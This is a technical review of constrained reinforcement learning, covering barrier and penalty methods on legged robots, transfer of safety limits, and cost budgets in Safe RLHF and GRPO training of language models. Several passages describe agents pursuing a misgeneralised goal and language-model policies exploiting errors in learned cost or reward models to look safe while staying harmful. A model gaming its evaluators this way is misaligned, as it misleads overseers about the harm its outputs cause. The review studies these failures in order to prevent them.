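In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers in simulation and ran them on two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, without further training. Some of their 11 constraints limit how often a joint leaves its permitted range of angle, speed or torque, and others limit foot slippage, unwanted body movement and departures from the intended gait.

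Kim and colleagues paired IPO's logarithmic barrier with TRPO. They also tried PPO, which was easier to implement but gave less stable training.

To let the barrier start from a policy that is over budget, Kim and colleagues move the limit. At each update, the working limit is

max( d, J_C + αd )

where J_C is the current policy's cost and α is a small number, 0.02 in most of their experiments. The working limit is always at least αd above the current cost, so the logarithm is defined. As the cost falls, the working limit falls with it until it reaches d.

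This solves the starting problem but makes the barrier softer. At the current policy, the slope of the barrier cannot exceed 1/(tαd), where t sets how sharply the barrier rises near the limit. In the shortcut example, with d = 0.25, α = 0.02 and t = 100, the largest slope is 2. Reward rises by 4 per unit of cost, so it outweighs the barrier and the agent moves towards always taking the shortcut. With t = 10, the largest slope is 20 and the barrier works. Kim and colleagues rescale their advantages, so these numbers do not apply directly to their robots, but the pattern matches their results, in which raising either t or α tenfold left some constraints violated after training.

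The robot's training conditions were much more varied than those in the diabetes study. The simulator generated hills, steps and stairs of increasing difficulty, and randomly varied ground friction, motor friction, sensor noise and delays. The constraints were applied to one network during training. A second network, which controlled the real robot, was trained to imitate the first using only the information available from real sensors, so it learned to respect the constraints only by imitation.

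Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with Raibo and checked the three constraints that its sensors can measure directly. The limit for each was 0.025, which allowed a joint to be outside its range for up to 2.5 per cent of the time on average.

| Constraint | Limit | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
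| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three costs stayed well within their limits, and two were lower than in simulation. A joint-angle cost of 0.007 is equivalent to each of the robot's 12 joints spending about 10 seconds of the 25 minutes outside its range. Unlike the diabetes results, these figures compare costs directly with the limits used in training.

The evidence covers only three of the 11 constraints, on one robot. Joint speed and torque were far below their limits in simulation too, so only the joint-angle result tests a limit the agent came reasonably close to. Kim and colleagues report no constraint costs on the real robot for a controller trained without constraints, so it is unclear how much of the compliance comes from the barrier and how much from varied training or cautious settings.

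### Random endings in PPO

*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", uses PPO. When the robot violates a constraint, the training episode may end at random, and the agent then loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. If the agent expects 50 more units of reward and a violation has a 10 per cent chance of ending the episode, the violation lowers its expected reward by 5 units.

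This is a soft constraint, since an action that earns more than 5 extra units would still be worthwhile. Unlike a fixed penalty, the expected loss scales with the reward. If all the rewards were ten times larger, it would be 50, and the balance between reward and safety would stay the same. But the method needs expected future reward to be positive, because otherwise ending the episode early would benefit the agent.

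The method in *CaT* requires only small changes to PPO's code and adds no computing time. *CaT* reports that Solo-12, a four-legged robot, moved with agility over difficult terrain in tests, and it describes the constraints as effective for both safety and style of movement. Agility is evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how often the robot violated the constraints. Later work has applied constrained learning to two-legged robots, including Bolt in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025).

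### P3O and fixed penalties on legged robots

Kim and colleagues also trained Raibo with P3O's hinge penalty, but they report its costs only in simulation. The table shows the constraints on which P3O's cost finished at or very near the limit.

| Constraint | Limit | Barrier | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Departure from the intended gait | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
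| Unwanted body movement | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Foot slippage, m/s | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Asymmetric movement | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

P3O's penalty is zero within the limit, so the agent has no incentive to keep a safety margin. Kim and colleagues report that the P3O agent violated some constraints, while the barrier agent satisfied all of them and earned slightly more reward. A change in conditions that raised joint-angle cost by a tenth would put the P3O agent over its limit but leave the barrier agent well within it. It is unknown whether P3O's costs would have risen in the real world, and the barrier agent's joint-angle cost fell there. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier project in which Gangapurwala and co-workers successfully used a variant of P3O on a real legged robot, but that project handled several of the constraints as weighted reward terms.

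Kim and colleagues tested whether the same fixed penalty weights work when an agent is retrained on a different robot. They built a second training set-up with no constraints and 12 reward terms, including penalties for straining the motors, slipping and moving the joints too far from a normal posture. They tuned the weights on Raibo, then trained a controller for Anymal C, which is about twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. They changed only the torque weight, which they scaled with the robot's mass.

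The new controller followed speed commands poorly and moved its joints far from the normal posture. The sizes of the reward terms had changed with the robot, so the posture penalty that worked on Raibo was too small on Anymal C. The set-up with constraints produced a controller that walked well without this retuning, because a limit on joint angle means the same thing on both robots. However, this controller's error in following speed commands rose from 0.37 on Raibo to 0.55 on Anymal C when both robots used the same form of reward.

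In a similar test, Kim and colleagues changed the reward instead of the robot. They doubled the weight on either low torque or smooth movement and retrained Raibo with the barrier. Raibo still met all the constraints, whereas a fixed penalty might have needed a new weight.

The two tests show that a limit can be easier to reuse than a penalty weight. Because the agent was retrained under the new conditions in both, they do not show which of the two keeps a trained agent safer when its surroundings change. The SafeLife experiments come closer to testing this for fixed penalties, but only on new levels of the same kind the agent trained on.

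## Why do learned limits fail to transfer, and what helps?

Penalties, multipliers and CPO act only during training, which produces a network that turns observations into action probabilities. A standard policy network receives no measurement of cost, so a rise in cost does not change its behaviour. This may be why PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, despite their differences, got worse by about the same amount on unfamiliar patients in the diabetes study.

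### A bound for changed surroundings

Some shift happens during training, because changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. PPO's clipping discourages large policy changes. But if the floor becomes more slippery and the policy stays the same, the probability ratio w is 1 for every action, so clipping has no effect. CPO's worst-case bound doesn't cover this case either, because it compares two policies in the same environment.

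A similar bound applies to a single policy in two environments. Suppose the transition probabilities differ between training and use by at most τ in total variation. This means that the probability of reaching any given set of next states after an action differs by at most τ. The cost function stays the same and assigns each step a cost between 0 and c_max.

1. The expected future cost from any state lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ).
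2. One step in the new environment moves at most τ of the probability, at worst from a state with no future cost to one with the highest. This adds at most τc_max/(1 − γ).
3. The same can happen at every step. Discounting gives these additions weights of γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying the last two results gives

change in J_C ≤ γτc_max / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 99, while the largest possible total discounted cost is 100. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a version of the bound that is twice as large, because its costs range from −1 to 1, and adds a term for changes in the cost function.

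Results of this type are called simulation lemmas, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) describes the original version as quite loose. A tighter bound comes from imagining two copies of the agent, one in each environment, that follow the same path until the environments first move them to different states. The chance that they separate is at most τ per step, so they have separated by step t with probability at most 1 − (1 − τ)^t. Adding up the discounted costs gives a bound of just under 50 for the same numbers.

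An agent can reach that figure. Suppose a robot never incurs a cost in training, but on the new floor it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of getting permanently stuck in a hazard. Its expected discounted cost is then about 50. If it leaves each hazard after one step, the cost is about 1. The cost therefore depends heavily on how quickly the agent recovers, which τ does not measure.

Total variation can also exaggerate a small physical change. In a deterministic simulator, slightly more friction might leave the robot a millimetre short of where it would have been before the change after every step. The two positions never coincide, so τ is 1 and the bound is useless, although the robot may behave almost exactly as before.

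### The shortcut becomes twice as costly

When the shortcut's cost doubles, an agent at p = 0.25 has an expected cost of 0.5, whether it learned its policy with a hinge penalty, a multiplier or CPO. The best permitted policy is now p = 0.125, with a reward of 6.5. An agent trained with a fixed penalty of λ = 5 would still have no cost, but only because it never takes the shortcut.

Further training could correct the policy, but someone would first have to measure its cost in use and decide to retrain. With exact estimates, P3O at κ = 5 would then lower p from 0.25 to 0.20, 0.16, 0.128 and finally 0.125, so the agent would collect four batches while over budget.

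### Learning the wrong cue

An agent can also fail because it learned to avoid something that accompanied the danger in training. Suppose every forklift in a training warehouse has a flashing light. A robot that stops for forklifts would still be safe in a warehouse where they are unlit, but a robot that stops for flashing lights would not. Both incur the same cost in training, so the cost constraint cannot distinguish them, whatever the budget, penalty weight or multiplier.

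The best-known evidence for this kind of mistake involves rewards rather than costs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin, because they had learned to move right.

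The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the intended one. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A little variety helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner, and agents trained with it anywhere in a small region around the corner still relied on location.

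It can be hard to predict which cue an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

These agents had no cost function or budget, so this is only an analogy for cost limits. The analogy is plausible because a cost advantage changes the policy network in the same way as a reward advantage. Costs could make the problem worse, because an agent that has learned to stay safe seldom meets danger, and later batches then contain few episodes that would distinguish the hazard from its cue.

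### Leaving part of the budget unused

The simplest remedy is to train with a budget smaller than the real limit. In the shortcut example, a training budget of 0.125 gives p = 0.125. If the shortcut's cost then doubles, the expected cost is 0.25, which equals the real limit. The smaller budget reduces the agent's reward from 7 to 6.5, and the agent would still exceed the limit if the cost tripled.

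Ni and Kamgarpour prove that a policy with a safety margin still meets its limit after a small enough change in the environment. If the policy stays inside its limit by ξ in one environment, it stays inside by at least ξ − εL in any environment within a distance ε. This distance is the largest difference between the two environments in rewards, costs, starting states or transitions. L grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor.

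A margin guarantees little protection on long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a cost of at most 1 per step and changes only to the transitions, the sharper bound above shows that a margin of 5 covers τ up to about 0.0005. In practice, a margin may cover much larger shifts. Kim and colleagues' walking robot had unused budget in simulation and stayed within its measured limits outdoors, although its varied training could also explain that.

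Setting a margin requires guessing how large the shift will be. A margin also gives little protection if the agent has learned the wrong cue for a hazard, since an agent that fails to recognise the hazard may exceed any reasonable budget.

### Varying the training conditions

Domain randomisation changes the simulator between episodes, for example by drawing friction or mass from a range. It can help with both causes of failure, because the agent practises in more conditions and misleading cues stop predicting danger. But it requires a simulator with adjustable settings and a designer who knows what will vary.

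The budget usually applies to the average cost over all training conditions. Suppose a shortcut costs 1 in half of the episodes and 2 in the other half, and the agent cannot tell which kind of episode it is in. If it takes the shortcut with probability p, its average cost is 1.5p, so a budget of 0.25 allows p = 1/6. In the dangerous half, the expected cost is then 1/3, above the budget.

An agent that can tell the two conditions apart can do better by taking the shortcut half the time when the cost is 1 and never when the cost is 2. Its average reward is then 7 and its average cost is 0.25, which satisfies the limit on average cost. But its expected cost when the shortcut is less dangerous is 0.5, twice the budget.

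### Planning for the worst environment

A robust CMDP applies the limit to every environment in a chosen set. Russel and colleagues and Mankowitz and colleagues proposed the idea, which Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, write as:

maximise the lowest J_R over the set, subject to the highest J_C over the set ≤ d

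If the set contains both versions of the shortcut and the agent cannot tell them apart, the answer is p = 0.125. The expected cost is 0.25 in the worse environment and 0.125 in the other, and the reward is 6.5 in both.

The guarantee covers only the environments in the set, so if the set is too small, the agent may meet conditions where the guarantee doesn't hold. Making the set too large leaves the agent needlessly cautious. Most methods also assume that the worst transition can occur separately for each state and action. This simplifies the calculation, but the resulting worst case can combine conditions that never occur together, such as ice under one step and dry ground under the next.

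Finding the worst environment usually requires an adjustable simulator or an adversary that interferes during training. Queeney and colleagues avoid both by changing the recorded data. Their method uses optimal transport, which measures the difference between two sets of outcomes by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. Unlike total variation, this measure can stay small when every outcome moves by a millimetre. The method works as follows:

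1. The agent acts in the ordinary training environment and stores each state, action and next state.
2. A second network changes the recorded next state to one with a higher predicted future cost. In the experiments, it could change each part of a movement by about 2 per cent on average, so a recorded step of 100 mm might become 102 mm.
3. The cost network learns to predict future cost from these altered transitions, so its estimates are pessimistic.
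4. Another network does the same for reward, choosing changes that lower the predicted return.
5. The safe learning algorithm updates the policy using both pessimistic estimates.

The agent never goes through the altered transitions, so they add no danger during training. The main theorem shows that, under mild technical conditions, changing the next states in this way gives the same result as searching over the whole set of environments, but the trained networks only approximate the best changes.

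### Results in altered simulators

Queeney and colleagues tested their method on five tasks with a simulated cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 100. They trained five policies per task and then changed the simulator's physical properties. The table shows the share of test cases that stayed within the budget, along with reward and cost relative to standard safe learning.

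| Training method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong property varied | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Risk-averse model uncertainty | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary acting 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary acting 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Optimal-transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |

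Standard safe learning stayed within its cost limit in only about half of the test cases. This is more direct evidence of failed transfer than the diabetes study offers, because it compares costs with the limit used in training.

Domain randomisation earned the most reward but broke the limit in nearly a quarter of cases, even though its training covered half of the test environments. Queeney and colleagues suggest that this is because it focuses on average performance. Most of its benefit disappeared when they varied a different property in training from the one that changed in testing.

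Risk-averse model uncertainty, an earlier method by Queeney and a co-author, considers a range of possible environments but guards less strictly against the worst one. In adversarial training, an adversary takes over some of the agent's actions and chooses them to raise cost. When the adversary took over 10 per cent of actions, adversarial training was about as safe as the optimal-transport method, but it earned less reward and incurred more cost during training.

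The optimal-transport method still failed in 13 per cent of cases, and it usually earned less reward than standard safe learning when the environment had not changed. The designer also has to choose the size of the perturbations. All the methods in the table build on CRPO, one of the methods in the diabetes study, so the results may differ for PPO with a soft penalty.

### Estimating the new dynamics on the job

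The methods so far prepare a policy in advance. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) instead let the agent estimate its new conditions while it runs. The agent cannot observe properties such as its mass or the friction of the ground, so it makes this estimate from the results of its actions.

Before deployment, neural networks learn to represent many possible dynamics as weighted sums. While the agent runs, the method finds the weights that best fit its recent movements. The policy receives these weights as extra inputs, so it can react to a slippery floor without retraining. A shield then samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and removes the actions whose predicted states are too close to danger.

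The shield uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to add a margin for prediction errors. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error then stays within the margin with at least 95 per cent probability if it is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that all orderings of the errors are equally likely. A sudden change in the environment breaks this condition, so Kwon and colleagues describe an adaptive version that adjusts the threshold as conditions change.

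They also add a safety term to the reward during training. The term penalizes an action by the predicted cost of similar actions, multiplied by the probability that the policy chooses them and divided by the policy's average predicted cost. Rare, dangerous actions can therefore score better than common, safer ones. If the average cost is 1, for example, a group of actions with a probability of 0.01 and a cost of 10 scores −0.1, while a group with a probability of 0.9 and a cost of 0.9 scores −0.81. This weighting leaves much of the protection against rare, dangerous actions to the shield.

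Kwon and colleagues report that their shield balances reward and safety better than their baselines on Safety Gymnasium tasks, even when hidden properties fall outside the training range, with only a modest slowdown. They also prove that the average cost is linked to the shield's prediction errors. The shield depends on weighted sums that can describe the new dynamics and on enough recent movements to find the right weights, so it protects the agent least just after a change.

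### Starting from a policy that is safe everywhere

Ni and Kamgarpour use constrained meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In simulation, their method builds a library of tasks that includes one similar to almost any task from the same distribution. It finds a good policy for each library task, plus one cautious policy that is safe in all of them.

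In the real task, the agent begins with the cautious policy. The method then picks the most promising policy in the library and, before each episode, chooses at random which of the two to follow. At first it rarely chooses the new policy. If the measured reward and cost match the predictions from training, it chooses the new policy more often. Otherwise, it discards that policy and tries another.

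If γ = 0.9, the difference between tasks is negligible and the cautious policy is predicted to stay 1 unit inside its limit, the agent at first follows the new policy in only about 5 per cent of episodes. The share is this low because the formula allows for the possibility that the new policy is as unsafe as possible and that the cautious one has only half its predicted margin.

With high probability, every mixture stays within the limit throughout testing. But the limit applies to the mixture's expected cost, so the agent may follow an unsafe policy for a whole episode, as long as it does so rarely enough.

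In the experiment, which resembles the shortcut example, an agent crosses a grid of 49 squares and sometimes moves in a random direction. When random moves are rare, the best policy takes a short route between two unsafe areas, and when they are common, it goes around the edge. On ten test tasks, the method and all three baselines stayed within the limit from the start. While learning, the method lost about half as much reward as the best baseline.

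All the methods started from the same cautious policy, found by solving the noisiest possible version of the grid exactly. For a real robot, a policy that is safe everywhere may be hard to find or may not exist. The guarantee also requires the new task to come from the training distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour leave shifts beyond that distribution to future work.

### Retraining without forgetting the old limits

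Retraining an agent for new conditions can make it unsafe in the old ones. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by limiting how much each network parameter may change.

One method starts with a list of every state in which some action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there. It then calculates a range for each network parameter such that any network whose parameters are all within their ranges prefers a safe action in every listed state. PPO trains on the new task as usual, but after each step the method moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end. This limits the parameters directly, which PPO's own clipping does not do.

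The researchers tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. After agents had learned one layout, the researchers used PPO to retrain them on another, with ten random seeds. Every method solved the new layout. When the retrained agents were tested on the first layout again, those trained with ordinary PPO were safe in 10 per cent of episodes, and those trained with SafeAdapt were safe in all of them.

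A soft alternative, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. With this method, the agent was safe in 60 per cent of episodes. As Anisimov and colleagues point out, a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty, a weakness it shares with soft cost penalties.

SafeAdapt certifies safety only in the old environment, so it does not stop the agent from falling through holes in a new one. It needs a finite number of states, a complete list of unsafe actions, and an agent that always chooses its most likely action. In the shortcut example, that last requirement would make a policy with p = 0.25 always take the long route, so SafeAdapt cannot preserve a limit that the agent meets by randomising.

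### Adding the remedies to PPO with a soft penalty

A tighter budget is the easiest limit to add, because the hinge penalty and the multiplier update both include the budget d. With a fixed penalty, which does not include d, the designer can only raise λ and check the resulting cost.

Training under varied conditions requires no change to the PPO algorithm. The designer can give each condition its own hinge or multiplier, as P3O does with one hinge per cost limit, so that the budget applies to each condition and not only to the average. This is a simple approximation to a robust CMDP with a short list of environments. Every batch then needs enough episodes from each condition to estimate its cost. At p = 0.25 and a cost of 1 per shortcut, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.04 with 100 episodes and 0.14 with 10.

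Optimal-transport perturbations would need more work to use with PPO. Queeney and colleagues apply them to one-step predictions from stored data, while PPO usually estimates advantages from the costs of many consecutive steps in a fresh batch. Those costs are recorded in the unaltered environment, so including them would make the estimates less pessimistic than the altered transitions are meant to make them.

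The adaptive shield can wrap a policy trained with any soft penalty, but the policy needs the estimated dynamics as inputs to adapt as well. Constrained meta-learning could use PPO to produce its library of policies, but its guarantee requires near-optimal policies with accurately known costs, which PPO does not ensure.

SafeAdapt uses PPO, and a soft penalty for the new task can go into the reward. One of its test games does this by giving a reward of −1 for each poisoned apple the agent collects. The penalty discourages unsafe behaviour in the new task, while the parameter ranges preserve safe behaviour in the old one.

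## Do cost constraints work for language models?

A robot's cost function can be a simple rule, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write such a rule for harmful answers from a language model, so developers usually train a second model to recognise them. The constraint methods apply almost unchanged, but the cost budget limits the second model's scores.

### From robot actions to written responses

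A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and the next token is the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses scores the finished text, so the whole response can also count as a single action. A cost model can score harm in the same way, with a budget that limits the average score over many prompts. In the shortcut example, the shortcut corresponds to a detailed answer to a dangerous request, and the long route to a refusal.

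RLHF usually includes another soft constraint already. For every token, the algorithm subtracts

β · ln( π / π_ref )

from the reward, where π is the probability that the model in training gives the token and π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model.

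PPO's clip compares the policy only with the one that produced the latest batch, so small changes can add up across batches. The divergence penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, where training started. This helps keep responses similar to those the reward and cost models learned from, but it does not measure harm. If the reference model gives dangerous advice, the penalty encourages the new model to do the same.

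### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used PPO with a learned multiplier to train Alpaca-7B, a language model that initially gave both harmless and harmful answers. They believe they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a thorough answer to a criminal request could rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

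The cost model was trained on both the harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe labels. The labels set the boundary at zero, so a positive cost C predicts that people would call the response harmful. The predicted probability that they would is 1/(1 + e^(−C)), which is 88 per cent for a cost of 2 and 5 per cent for a cost of −3.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since training could not guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset a very harmful one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, which meets the later limit. In Safety Gym, costs are never negative, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one.

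The algorithm updates the multiplier λ by the usual rule, but applies it to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. As in Stooke and colleagues' method, it also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. On its own, this division would shrink the weight of the divergence penalty as λ rose, from 0.1 at λ = 0 to 0.02 at λ = 4. Dai and colleagues avoid this by putting half the penalty in the reward and half in the cost. The 1 + λ then cancels, and the weight stays at β/2, or 0.05 in their experiments.

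The printed cost loss takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped terms, whereas P3O takes the higher. Code that implemented the printed formula exactly would not correct large increases in the probability of costly responses.

### Three rounds of training

Each round produced a new model, from Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. The researchers generated responses with the current model, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

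Crowdworkers labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. Human judges also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the resulting Elo ratings were 364 points higher for Beaver-v3 than for Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness.

People made these judgements, not the cost model, so the improvement cannot come only from learning to score well on the cost model. But the drop reflects all the changes over three rounds, including the fresh labels and new attack prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of the multiplier. The evaluation prompts also included a tenth of the attack prompts collected in each round, so some of them resembled the training prompts.

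Dai and colleagues came closer to isolating the multiplier's effect in a separate experiment. They trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than the learned multiplier. This agrees with Spoor and colleagues' results for simple robots, but they tried about 25 weights per task. With only seven weights tested here, an untested one between 1 and 5 might have matched the learned multiplier.

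### When the cost model is wrong

A simulator can detect directly whether a robot has hit something, but a cost model can only estimate whether a language model's response is harmful. In Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6 per cent of the first round's test responses as safe or unsafe, compared with 84.5 per cent in the second round and 85.9 per cent in the third.

Training can make such errors more serious. Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 responses are harmful and the cost model detects 45 of them. If training removes every response that the cost model detects, the measured rate of harm falls to zero while the true rate is still at least 5 per cent. The cost model's detection rate has then fallen from 90 per cent to zero. If the undetected responses earn high rewards, PPO will make them more common.

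A robot's policy can also exploit a badly written cost function, but a learned cost function has many more errors to exploit. Dai and colleagues collected new labels for the latest model's responses in each round, which can help correct these errors in the next cost model. The new labels cannot correct the current cost model's scores while the policy is exploiting them.

The same thing happens with reward models. Past some point, higher scores go with worse text, which researchers call over-optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop it in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's reply overlapped in wording with a human reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking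 a question. The researchers judged the results by averaging other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity.

When PPO maximised either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the two separate proxy points, so the researchers fitted a surface to the data from all the runs and took its peak.

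Their most successful method makes staying close to the original model the objective and treats the rewards as constraints, requiring each one to equal its proxy point. The multipliers can be negative, so the algorithm pushes a reward down if it goes too high. At the end of training, this method scored slightly better than a version that only required the rewards to be high enough. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had picked the best weights from ten trial runs. Moving the thresholds 10 per cent up or down gave worse results.

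Capping the rewards while maximising their sum, the method that most resembles an ordinary cost limit, performed less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Their approach also requires some access to the true objective to find the proxy points, and they tested it with only two rewards, on one small model and without human judges.

A budget sets how much harm is acceptable, and it can also reduce the policy's incentive to exploit errors in the cost model. Unlike a fixed penalty, a Lagrange multiplier shrinks once the average cost is within the budget, so the policy gains less from lowering its scores further. This helps only if the budget lies in the range where the cost model's scores still track harm.

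### Removing PPO's value network

Many recent systems replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the clipped objective but doesn't need a network to predict future reward. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

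GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that the response is harmful, and the penalty is λp. Four responses have p = 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 0, their rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. With λ = 4, they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. In both cases the standardised advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, so raising λ doesn't make GRPO discourage the last response more strongly.

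When reward and cost differ, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that changing one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the reward and of every other constraint. To address this, they standardise the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using the multipliers. They acknowledge that this no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian, but report that it kept closer to the specified limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, with equal or better task performance.

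*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested cost constraints on Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. Training set a 10 per cent budget for each of two rates: harmful help and refusals of harmless requests. The second budget blocks the easiest way to meet the first, which is to refuse everything.

An existing language model scored the responses. It ranked them well but overstated refusals, giving an average refusal probability of 0.18 on harmless prompts where the labelled rate was 0.02. With an error of +0.16, a measured rate of 0.10 would require an impossible true rate of −0.06. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising even though the model being trained refused only about 2 per cent of harmless requests, and this mistaken penalty worked against the limit on harm.

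Han used a few hundred labelled training responses to correct the scores, but applied the correction only in the penalty and the multiplier update. The base reward still used the original scores because the correction gives many different responses the same value, which would erase distinctions within a group. The table shows averages over three seeds. The held-out set has 1,037 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and HADES is a separate benchmark with harmful intent hidden in images.

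| Training | Harmful responses: held-out set | Harmful responses: HADES |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a budget | 8.9% | 28.9% |
| Budget with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Budget with corrected scores | 4.8% | 12.8% |

Correcting the scores mattered more than adding the budget. The language model that evaluated the results also supplied the labels for the correction, which could have biased the evaluation in the correction's favour. However, labels from a different model gave similar results in a related version of the method, and one person who checked 200 responses mostly agreed with the evaluating model. The study has a single author, and an AI research agent wrote and ran the code, so the numbers need independent confirmation.

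Han also compared learned and fixed weights, using a different scorer and one seed. With a learned multiplier, which peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42, the model gave harmful answers to 7.6 per cent of held-out prompts. A constant weight of 2 did about as well, at 8.1 per cent, but a constant weight of 1.42 gave 12.0 per cent, hardly better than no penalty. A designer who reused the final multiplier as a fixed weight in a new run would have lost nearly all the benefit of the penalty. The weight of 2 did not transfer to the first scorer, where it gave 9.7 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the corrected budget.

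### Research methods and common practice

According to Girgis and colleagues, people who fine-tune large models commonly set the weights by hand and keep them fixed. The evidence for learned cost limits comes largely from small models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, reuses Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models to train a model with only 70 million parameters.

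Some successors to Safe RLHF aim for stronger guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF and notes that the earlier method gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two Lagrangian algorithms that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model. It also covers conversations that continue indefinitely, whereas Safe RLHF covered only single responses. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has the stricter goal that every policy run during training meet the limits, even those tried only to gather feedback.

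*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and uses a multiplier to choose among its outputs. The simplest version samples several complete responses and picks the one with the best combination of reward and cost. It came close to methods that retrain the model. A developer could change the cost budget without retraining, but the choice of response still depends on the cost model's scores.

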